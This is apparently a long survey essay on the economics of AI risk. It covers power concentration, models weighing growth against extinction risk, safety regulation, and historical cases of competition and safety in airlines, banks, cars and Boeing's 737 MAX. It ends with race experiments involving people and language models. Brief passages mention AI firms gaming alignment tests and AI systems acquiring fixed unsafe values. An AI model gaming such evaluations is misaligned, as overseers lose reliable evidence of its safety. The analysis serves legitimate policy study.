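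In this account, democratic capitalism worked so well after 1945 partly because of the kind of machines people happened to invent. Still, in an article for LSE, Boix argues that automation should have milder political effects now than at the start of industrialisation, because rich countries have far more to share. He is more worried that politicians are becoming less accountable to voters, and that full automation could stop or reverse growth in developing countries, which have relied on cheap labour.

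Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, puts more of the blame on market power. In ordinary competition, he writes in Project Syndicate, many firms survive with low profits, but a race to develop a technology leaves only one or a few winners. These winners can then buy up challengers and protect themselves with patents, so creative destruction fails to displace them, and they use their wealth to influence politics. He estimates that monopoly profits reached 31% of American corporate income in the Gilded Age (1870–1914) and have reached about 25% since 1981.

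Kurz's estimate is consistent with Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, since a small share of an enormous social benefit can still be a large share of corporate income. But it conflicts with Shapiro and Yurukoglu, who found no widespread decline in competition. Kurz counts profit above the normal return on capital as monopoly profit, but some of that profit repays firms for research and the risk that it would fail. And the first Gilded Age did not last. As Kurz himself says, Americans elected governments that broke up trusts and later passed the New Deal.

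Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario he calls a tail risk, meaning a very bad outcome that is possible but not the most likely. In this scenario, governments that need growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules on land, energy and data. Governments also finance and guard these companies, so the industry gradually merges with the security services. Other firms reorganise around AI, and once they have dismissed their staff, their AI suppliers can raise prices and take most of their profit. When income tax receipts collapse, governments have to ask the AI companies for money, and the companies gain a say in how governments spend it. The companies could also punish critics by quietly giving them a worse model.

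Much of this depends on frontier models staying expensive. Carvalho notes that if rivals can catch up cheaply, as the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to show with an open-weight model in January 2025, the leading firms will have much less power. Even then, elites would need everyone else less. People might also stop learning to do things they expect machines to do better, which would make them easier to replace.

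His main remedy is competition policy, which is in tension with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that mergers can make an AI race safer. Having fewer companies may reduce racing but give each company more political power.

### Capitalism or rivalry

Butterick blames capitalism, and argues that AI strengthens its old tendency to replace workers and concentrate wealth. In his view, investors are pouring money into AI because they expect it to do both. He compares AI to the mechanical tomato harvester, which only large growers could afford. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and about 32,000 jobs were lost.

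He expects AI companies to hand out benefits directly, much like the owners of a company town. People may then side with the companies against the government. These benefits would also come with fewer rights. The First Amendment stops the government from cutting off people's unemployment pay for criticising it, but a company could withdraw benefits from its critics.

In a 2024 cover story on AI for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Garrison Lovely connects this critique with the fear of human extinction. An obedient AI that could do any job would be an ideal employee for the owners of capital, since it would need no wages or rest and would never join a union. Lovely thinks arguments between people who fear extinction and people who worry about present harms obscure the important divide, which is between those who want to make AI more profitable and those who want to make it more humane.

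Other critics think that any rivalry would produce the same result. The Soviet Union had no private arms industry, but it built thousands of nuclear weapons and a huge secret biological weapons programme, from which anthrax escaped in 1979 and killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Kulveit and colleagues are closer to this view, since competition between states does as much damage in their account as competition between firms. Anticapitalists can reply that a government has to care about stability and its own popularity, while a company can leave others to deal with the harm it causes. This suggests that firms would move faster, but it doesn't show that governments would be safe.

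The two camps would disagree about what would happen if a government nationalised its AI companies. If the profit motive is the main problem, nationalisation should slow development and give the public the gains. If rivalry is the main problem, the race with other countries would continue. Nationalisation could also make rulers less dependent on their citizens, as it did in Andersen and Ross's account of oil, where it put the money directly into rulers' hands.

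### Votes, shares and slow adoption

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal companies run by AI systems, responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that humans will still elect representatives and regulate AI, and can redistribute what it earns. Taxes might even do less damage than they do now, because an AI system may not want leisure and so may have no reason to work less when the tax rate rises.

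Pensioners give this reply some support. Most of them no longer work or fight, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Anyone who thinks governments care only about productive people has to explain this spending. The critics can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that a government that cancelled an election would still need human police and soldiers to cooperate. So the vote may be enough to protect people whose work is not needed, as long as governments still need people to enforce the result.

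Citizens could also own part of the AI economy. Norway's oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per person. A 3% return on that would pay each Norwegian about $9,000 a year. If people held such shares in their own names, they would depend less on the government's goodwill than if they lived on benefits, which partly answers Kulveit and colleagues. But a government has to create such a system while it still has a reason to, and *Position* makes the same argument for taxing AI early.

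There may be plenty of time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Factories took roughly 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to consist of directing and checking AI, which would keep people necessary and in charge.

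Rapid progress on METR's tasks does not refute this, since their argument is about adoption, not what the best models can do. But AI may spread faster than electricity did, because office workers already have the computers they need to use it, and AI can do some of the work of reorganising a firm. New companies can also start without old habits. If AI eventually did nearly everything, a slow transition would only delay the loss of bargaining power.

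AI could strengthen citizens as well as their rulers. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer could use it to contest an eviction or a refused benefit, and a local newspaper could check thousands of public contracts for fraud. How much this helps depends on who controls the models. No company or government can cut off a critic who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, although this also makes such models harder to keep away from criminals. But a better legal argument only helps against a government that obeys its courts, and AI advice cannot defend citizens against an army.

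## Whether growing richer makes a society safer

People in rich countries pay for safer cars, cleaner water and more medical care than people in poor ones can afford. If societies generally buy more safety as they grow richer, fast growth under existing institutions could lower the total risk of catastrophe. But if growth brings new dangers sooner than protection against them, it could raise that risk. Economists have built several models of this question and reached different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether stagnation is safe and how well society makes decisions about risk.

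### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year society uses it. Society can stop at any time and keep the living standard it has reached. Jones says he made up the 1%, and he chose 10% growth as an assumption favorable to AI.

Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. A 1% risk of losing everything therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society continues. As people get richer, v rises, and society stops when

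v = growth ÷ risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people grow richer, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. If it is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Relative risk aversion | v when consumption is c times today's | Consumption when society stops | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction |
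|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is 5. This is below 6, so in all three cases society shouldn't use AI at all.

The first two rows differ so much because well-being has an upper limit in the second row but not the first. With a risk aversion of 2, a person's well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich she becomes. In another version of the model, society takes a single gamble at the start, and it should accept a risk of at most about 7% even if the prize is immediate infinite consumption.

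Who decides therefore matters a lot. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. If the people who run AI companies have a risk aversion of 1 and the public has 2, the companies will want to take seven or eight times as much risk as the public. But Jones also points out that poor people gain more from growth and so have more reason to gamble. A worldwide vote would not necessarily favour caution.

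### When AI also saves lives

A much larger one-time risk is worth taking if AI also cures diseases. Suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The largest risk worth taking then rises from 4.9% to 29% for a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for a risk aversion of 3. It rises this much because people value extra consumption less as they get richer, but still value extra years of life as much.

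This result depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Either way, each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about lives further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means living about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now lengthens the average life if

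(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also asks how long to delay launching AI while safety research lowers the risk, since hardly anyone has to choose between launching now and never launching. With his figures, a person has about a one-in-40 chance of dying during each year of delay. If the risk from AI is 20% and halves every two years, it is best to wait about three years and launch when the risk is between 6% and 7%. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years. He would rather reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system.

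These calculations count only people alive today. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which included future generations, found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Voters and governments do give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, as one participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied to critics, but that doesn't show they are right to do so. The calculations also assume that new treatments work and reach everybody soon after launch. If the treatments took 20 years to arrive, many of the people a fast launch is meant to save would die anyway.

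### Hurrying through a dangerous period

In Jones's model, a society that stops using AI is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reject this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* because nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would still exist. If the risk from these weapons and pathogens stayed at 0.1% a year, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000.

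Suppose society is passing through a stage of technology with a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe, and that better technology will eventually end the danger. If the stage lasts 40 years, the total risk is 18%. If society develops twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the total risk is 9.5%. If later stages are never safe enough, catastrophe eventually comes at any speed of development. So as long as risk depends only on the level of technology, faster progress cannot make long-run survival less likely.

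Trammell and Aschenbrenner think later stages could be safer because richer people will pay more for safety. In their illustration,

yearly risk = k × A × x²

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society actually enjoys, and k is a constant. If technology doubles and nothing else changes, the risk doubles. But if society keeps its old living standard and spends the whole gain on safety, x halves and so does the risk, because 2 × ¼ = ½.

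A poor society prefers consumption to safety. As it grows richer, extra consumption adds less to well-being and survival becomes more valuable, so it spends a larger share of its resources on safety. In a simulation that starts in about 1949, society spends nothing on safety for the first century, and the yearly existential risk rises to a little under 0.2%. After that, society devotes more and more of its growth to safety. In the long run, consumption rises by 0.8% a year instead of a possible 2%, and risk falls by 0.4% a year. This rise and fall in risk is called an existential risk Kuznets curve.

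In this simulation, the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. If relative risk aversion is 1 or less, people never value safety enough compared with consumption, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Speed is also less helpful if the danger comes from inventing things rather than from having them. If each invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, a society that makes a hundred inventions faces the same total risk whether it takes ten years or fifty. But if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, for instance because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before the next, the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that good policy can offset this effect, but mostly after society has started to give up consumption for safety.

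In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), drew the lesson that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun," though it also quotes the paper's explanation that growth above some rate can increase total risk. The safest pace for AI could therefore be well above zero but well below the pace of a race.

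### Who chooses the safer path

In this theory, a planner sets safety spending and takes everyone's losses into account. Competing firms do not take all of these losses into account, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. The theory therefore depends on a government making up the difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner. They also give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology moves. In that case, acceleration can turn a danger that society might have survived into certain catastrophe.

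To see how much the speed of government matters, suppose that four dangerous technologies are coming, each with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe from its arrival until a government brings it under control. If that takes ten years each time, the total risk is 33%, however quickly the technologies arrive. If they arrive so close together that overworked officials need 15 years for each, the risk is 45%. If growth pays for better regulators who need only five years, it is 18%.

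Current spending on reducing existential risk is a poor sign. American officials value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on the risk from AI is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly understates the real effort because it omits costs such as regulation. But even a hundred times that amount would have been only about 0.01% of world output.

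Rich societies can spend heavily once they see a danger. An earlier draft of Jones's paper estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But voters could easily see deaths from Covid, as they can see deaths in a famine.

Rivalry between countries is another obstacle. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can lead governments to build dangerous technology no matter how rich their people are. The history of nuclear weapons supports this. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986 and has since fallen to around 12,000. The fall mainly followed arms treaties and the end of the Cold War, and Russia made many of its cuts while its economy was shrinking, even though the overall pattern looks like a Kuznets curve. Growiec and Prettner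 (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that AI risk may never start to fall if countries fail to coordinate, or if AI systems acquire fixed values before people have made them safe.

### What happened with pollution

The idea that risk rises and then falls with income comes from research on pollution. The economist Simon Kuznets suggested in 1955 that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. In the 1990s, researchers found a similar pattern in environmental data and called it the environmental Kuznets curve.

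The best-known evidence is *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), in which Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared air and water pollution in many countries. Most kinds of pollution rose as poor countries grew richer and then began to fall, usually before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. In the United States, for example, sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by more than 90% since 1970, while the economy has more than tripled in size.

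Growth did not clean the air by itself. Grossman and Krueger thought that the strongest link between income and cleaner air was public demand for regulation. Governments often waited for a disaster before acting. Britain was already one of the world's richest countries when a smog killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952, but Parliament did not pass the Clean Air Act until 1956.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first seemed. William Harbaugh, Arik Levinson and David Wilson (2002) reexamined the relationship between income and pollution using corrected and longer records of urban air pollution. They found that the shape of the curve changed a lot with the choice of years, cities and statistical method, and that the data gave little support for the idea that pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow. A country can also appear cleaner because it imports goods from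 dirtier factories abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do.

The most important failure is on carbon dioxide. Emissions per person in the United States have fallen by about a third since the early 1970s, but they are still around seven times India's. Global emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. Most of the harm from a country's emissions falls on other countries and later generations, so its voters have less reason to pay for cuts. The gas also accumulates in the atmosphere, so temperatures keep rising even after emissions start to fall.

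AI harms that fall on a country's own citizens, such as fraud, may well follow the same curve as city smog, rising and then falling as the country grows richer. A catastrophe that crosses borders is more like carbon dioxide, because much of the harm falls on other countries. Governments did phase out CFCs, which also cause harm across borders, but manufacturers could switch to other gases. The comparison with pollution is also optimistic, because a country can clean up its air late and still recover, but it might not survive an AI catastrophe.

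### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that already exists. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

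In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, people find out after 20 years on average. Each year without evidence of harm therefore lowers the probability that the technology is harmful, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous industries and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8%.

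Faster growth is a reason to wait longer before adopting a technology, because the damage grows with the technology's power. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year is worth about $71 today. If it grows by 3.8% a year, it is worth $500. Waiting gives up only the extra output during the delay.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the choice of 3.8%, which is barely below the discount rate. The result also reverses in industries where the possible damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, so faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner there. The model assumes that people learn about the danger over time even if nobody uses the technology. If they learn mainly from use, a few early trials become more valuable and people learn less from a long wait.

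Private firms adopt the technology too fast in this model because they ignore part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great damage to democracy, so one of the most harmful uses could be among the first. A uniform tax slows adoption everywhere but cannot change this order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest also banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until its risks are clearer.

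A tax that varied by industry could fully correct the problem. For an industry whose damage to others would equal its own output, their formula implies an initial tax of about 36% of output when growth is 2.6%. The tax would then fall as a share of output with each year that passed without a disaster.

### What a year of delay costs

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology is safe, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume it isn't. Estimating how much danger a delay adds is one way to compare these views. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, today's yearly risk from all technology is about 0.1%. Even if advanced AI would remove that risk entirely, delaying it by a year lowers the chance of survival by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by more than that. With Bostrom's assumptions about curing ageing, and a 20% risk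 from AI, the delay would have to reduce that risk by about 2 percentage points.

Either is easy to meet if safety research uses the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this condition for a single AI company that must meet two limits. Its monthly risk of catastrophe must stay below roughly 1%, and no advance may come more than 12 months late, because a rival might then overtake the company.

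In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the acceptable risk without further safety research, so researchers must halve the risk nearly six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's assumed productivity, and the full reduction takes about 17 months. Full-speed development again takes 18 months, so the company has at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can bring the risk down to an acceptable level in that time.

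Growing resources make safety easier to achieve. The company's computing power quadruples in a year, so if it spends the first year on safety, it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into more safety research. Under one such plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The company becomes safer as its resources grow because it delays its most dangerous work while they grow. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

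## When competition has made products safer, and when more dangerous

Theoretical models can show competition making products safer or more dangerous, depending on the numbers put into them. Researchers have also tracked accidents over decades of competition among airlines, banks and carmakers. Competition made these industries safer in some cases and more dangerous in others, and the reasons for the difference help in judging how it might affect the safety of AI.

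### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978, the American government decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. When Congress ended these controls, many people feared that price competition would lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training, which passengers cannot see.

*Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reviewed the evidence up to 1990. Accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before. This was roughly in line with the trend since 1955, so competition doesn't seem to have made flying more dangerous, but there is little sign that it caused the improvement. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, when they should have become more common if airlines were skimping on maintenance.

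Cheaper tickets also saved lives because some people flew instead of driving. By one estimate, deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose found this implausibly high, but even a fifth of that effect would have saved more than 300 people a year, more than the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any year of the previous decade.

New airlines had a worse record on passenger deaths than established ones, but most studies found that they did no worse on accidents overall. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying was about one in 870,000 per flight on 19 new jet airlines, compared with one in 11.8 million on established ones. The passenger deaths on the new airlines came from only three crashes, each on a different airline.

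Less profitable airlines have tended to be less safe. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their accident rates a year later. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate was about 7.4% lower, for example 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. This average effect is only borderline significant, but the link is stronger when Rose compares each airline with its own record in other years, so it is unlikely that good management simply explains both the profits and the safety. The link was strongest for the smaller airlines in the study. It was not clear for the very largest, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely.

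A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 complicates this. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their recent level. A company may be most dangerous when a small saving would let it reach its target.

Passengers did little to punish unsafe airlines. When an airline had a fatal crash between 1962 and 1985, its shares fell by about 1.5% on average over two days. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, bookings on DC-10 flights fell by about a third for the first two weeks, but were almost back to normal within eight weeks. If customers return this quickly, the fear of losing them can't explain much of the safety record.

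Regulation probably explains more. The 1978 law deregulated fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety rules in force. In the same year, the FAA tightened its rules for small commuter airlines, and their passenger death rate then fell by more than half. The airline record is good evidence that airlines can compete on price and stay safe under a strict regulator, but it doesn't show how competition would have affected safety without one.

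### Banks with less to lose

When a bank fails, its owners lose the profits it would have earned. Economists call the value of those future profits the bank's charter value, and competition reduces it.

Suppose a risky lending strategy has an 80% chance of earning a bank's owners an extra 10 and a 20% chance of ruining the bank, in which case they lose its charter. If the charter is worth 60, the expected loss of 12 exceeds the expected gain of 8, so the owners avoid the strategy. If competition cuts the charter's value to 30, the expected loss falls to 6 and they adopt it. Depositors would normally demand higher interest from such a bank, but they have no reason to if the government insures their money.

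Keeley used this mechanism in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) to explain why American banks got into serious trouble in the 1980s after decades of calm. Deposit insurance had existed for about 50 years, and every bank paid the same rate for it regardless of risk. A 1988 version of the paper drew on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Keeley found that banks took more risk as their charter values declined.

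A bank's market value and its risk can affect each other, so later researchers looked for changes in competition that banks had not caused. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) used the removal of American states' barriers to out-of-state banks. States opened to one another at different times, and a bank near a newly opened border faced more competition than one far away in the same state. Among 446 bank holding companies between 1987 and 1995, moving from fairly low to fairly high competition (the 25th to the 75th percentile) raised risk by about 50%. Banks facing more competition earned less, lent more to new customers and moved into less traditional business.

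However, they measure risk by how much a bank's share price swings and how far it drops on bad days, not by how often banks fail. An older study of the same reforms found that loan losses went down. There is also a good theoretical reason why competition might make banks safer. Competing banks charge less for loans, so borrowers are less likely to go bankrupt and have less reason to gamble with the money.

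*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship, positive or negative, between competition and stability. The results depended a lot on how researchers defined the two. An average near zero could mean that competition hardly matters, or that large positive and negative effects cancel out.

How much a valuable charter restrains a bank may depend partly on the bank's capital. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that a valuable charter restrained banks less in later years, when they had to hold more capital and supervisors paid more attention to risk. Owners with more of their own money at stake have a reason to be careful even if future profits are low. But the data end in 2003, and American banks needed a government rescue five years later, so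 higher capital requirements and closer supervision had not solved the problem.

The same reasoning suggests that an AI company with years of secure profits ahead has a lot to lose from a disaster, while one about to run out of money does not.

### Cars and published crash tests

Car buyers, unlike airline passengers, can look up how well a particular model protects them. The American government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s, and a European consumer programme, Euro NCAP, followed in 1997. Carmakers complained that Euro NCAP's tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but Volvo's S40 did so within months. The Rover 100 got one star, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it at the end of the year, although the design was old and would probably have been dropped soon anyway.

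Cars with better ratings have been safer in real crashes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found in 2011 that drivers of cars with its best side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die when hit on the driver's side than drivers of cars with its worst.

Carmakers also learned to pass the test. In 2012, the Institute began crashing cars into a barrier that overlapped only a quarter of the front, on the driver's side. Only three of the first 11 models did well, and carmakers strengthened their designs. In 2016, the Institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did as well. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the Institute was testing. AI companies could similarly raise their models' alignment scores without making the models safer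 in situations that the tests don't cover.

Published ratings did much less for people outside the car. Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection from the start but reported it separately, and carmakers made slow progress until it became part of the overall rating in 2009. Buyers may even increase the danger to others by choosing heavy cars to protect themselves. The economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated in 2014 that being in a crash with a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises a person's risk of death by 47%. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, while cars kept getting better at protecting their occupants. Larger vehicles probably explain only part of that rise.

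### The 737 MAX

Boeing's customers are airlines, which know far more about aircraft than passengers do. This did not prevent the worst recent failure in commercial aviation.

In December 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 Airbus jets the following July. Within weeks, Boeing gave up the idea of designing a new aircraft and decided to put larger engines on the 737. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

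A US House committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs on the 737 MAX, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to present the MAX as almost the same as the previous model. The FAA agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, out of the pilots' manual, so even expert buyers didn't know about the hazard.

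The FAA delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees, who worked on the regulator's behalf but depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently, partly because Boeing's documents described it in fragments.

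The FAA was also slow to act on what it did know. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than having MCAS check a second sensor would have. Boeing could pay, but the prospect of paying for a disaster only deters people who think it might happen, and Boeing's managers hadn't believed that the danger was serious.

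Most of that penalty came from regulators rather than passengers' choices, as in an earlier case Rose describes. The maker of the DC-10 lost about 10% of its market value after one crashed in Chicago in 1979 and another 10% when the FAA grounded the whole fleet.

The Boeing case is not evidence against competition in general, because the market has only two large sellers and customers who wanted to switch faced a wait of several years for an Airbus. But Boeing was under pressure because a rival was about to take its most important customers and it could catch up only by taking a shortcut, and AI companies might face the same situation.

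### Damage a company cannot pay for

Liability deters a company only up to what the company is worth. The law professor Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem. A firm worth $10 billion that risks causing $1,000 billion of harm could pay at most 1% of the cost.

Suppose the chance of such a disaster is one in 1,000 each year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm can expect to lose at most $10 million. A safety programme that removed the danger for $50 million a year would be well worth it for society, but a firm that cared only about profit would reject it. If the possible harm were only $5 billion, the firm would bear all of it and liability would work as intended. The firm's incentive to prevent a disaster therefore gets weaker, relative to the harm, as the disaster gets worse.

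Larger companies have more to lose, but victims could collect less than a company's market value. Most of an AI company's value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and much of that value would disappear if its product caused a catastrophe.

Firms have little reason to insure against damages they could never pay, but governments can require them to. The economist Judson Boomhower found that after Texas made oil and gas producers put up bonds against environmental damage, about 6% of them left the industry almost immediately and pollution fell sharply. The producers that left were mostly small firms that tended to have poor environmental records.

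American law requires nuclear reactor owners to contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion if an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, which gives them a reason to care about the safety of one another's plants. A similar fund for AI companies could cover large accidents but not $1 trillion in harm, which a government would have to prevent.

### Races between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how individuals behave when they are losing a race to build AI, something no industry's record shows. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies.

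In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved her one and a half steps and earned her more in that round. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

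The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. After the first round, players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. Players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by their choices between gambles, didn't predict what they did either. The 10% group chose unsafe development more often, 64% of the time. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so something other than the risk may explain its higher rate.

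The rules may explain why a higher maximum had so little effect. Even the smallest lead won the whole prize. In a nine-round game against someone who always played safe, a single unsafe round would be enough to win, with only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group.

The paper's evidence is too weak to support its title. The title's result comes from an analysis the researchers chose after seeing these results. If both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, for example from a probability of 50% to 57%. This effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players who had themselves just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effects are in the opposite direction.

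There is better evidence that players copied their rivals. In the same analysis, when a player was level with her rival and had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds that she would then play unsafe too by about 80%, for example from a probability of 50% to 65%. The effect was smaller, and just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance.

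Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show that competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. Real AI companies may impose most of the harm on other people, which would presumably make them less careful, but they also have boards, lawyers and regulators, and far more than £2 at stake. The experiment does show that people may respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when a setback would hurt nobody else.

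In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had each of seven language models play the same game against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Some models responded much more to risk than people did. Claude Opus 5, for example, nearly always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

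The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the leaders took more risks than those at the back. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

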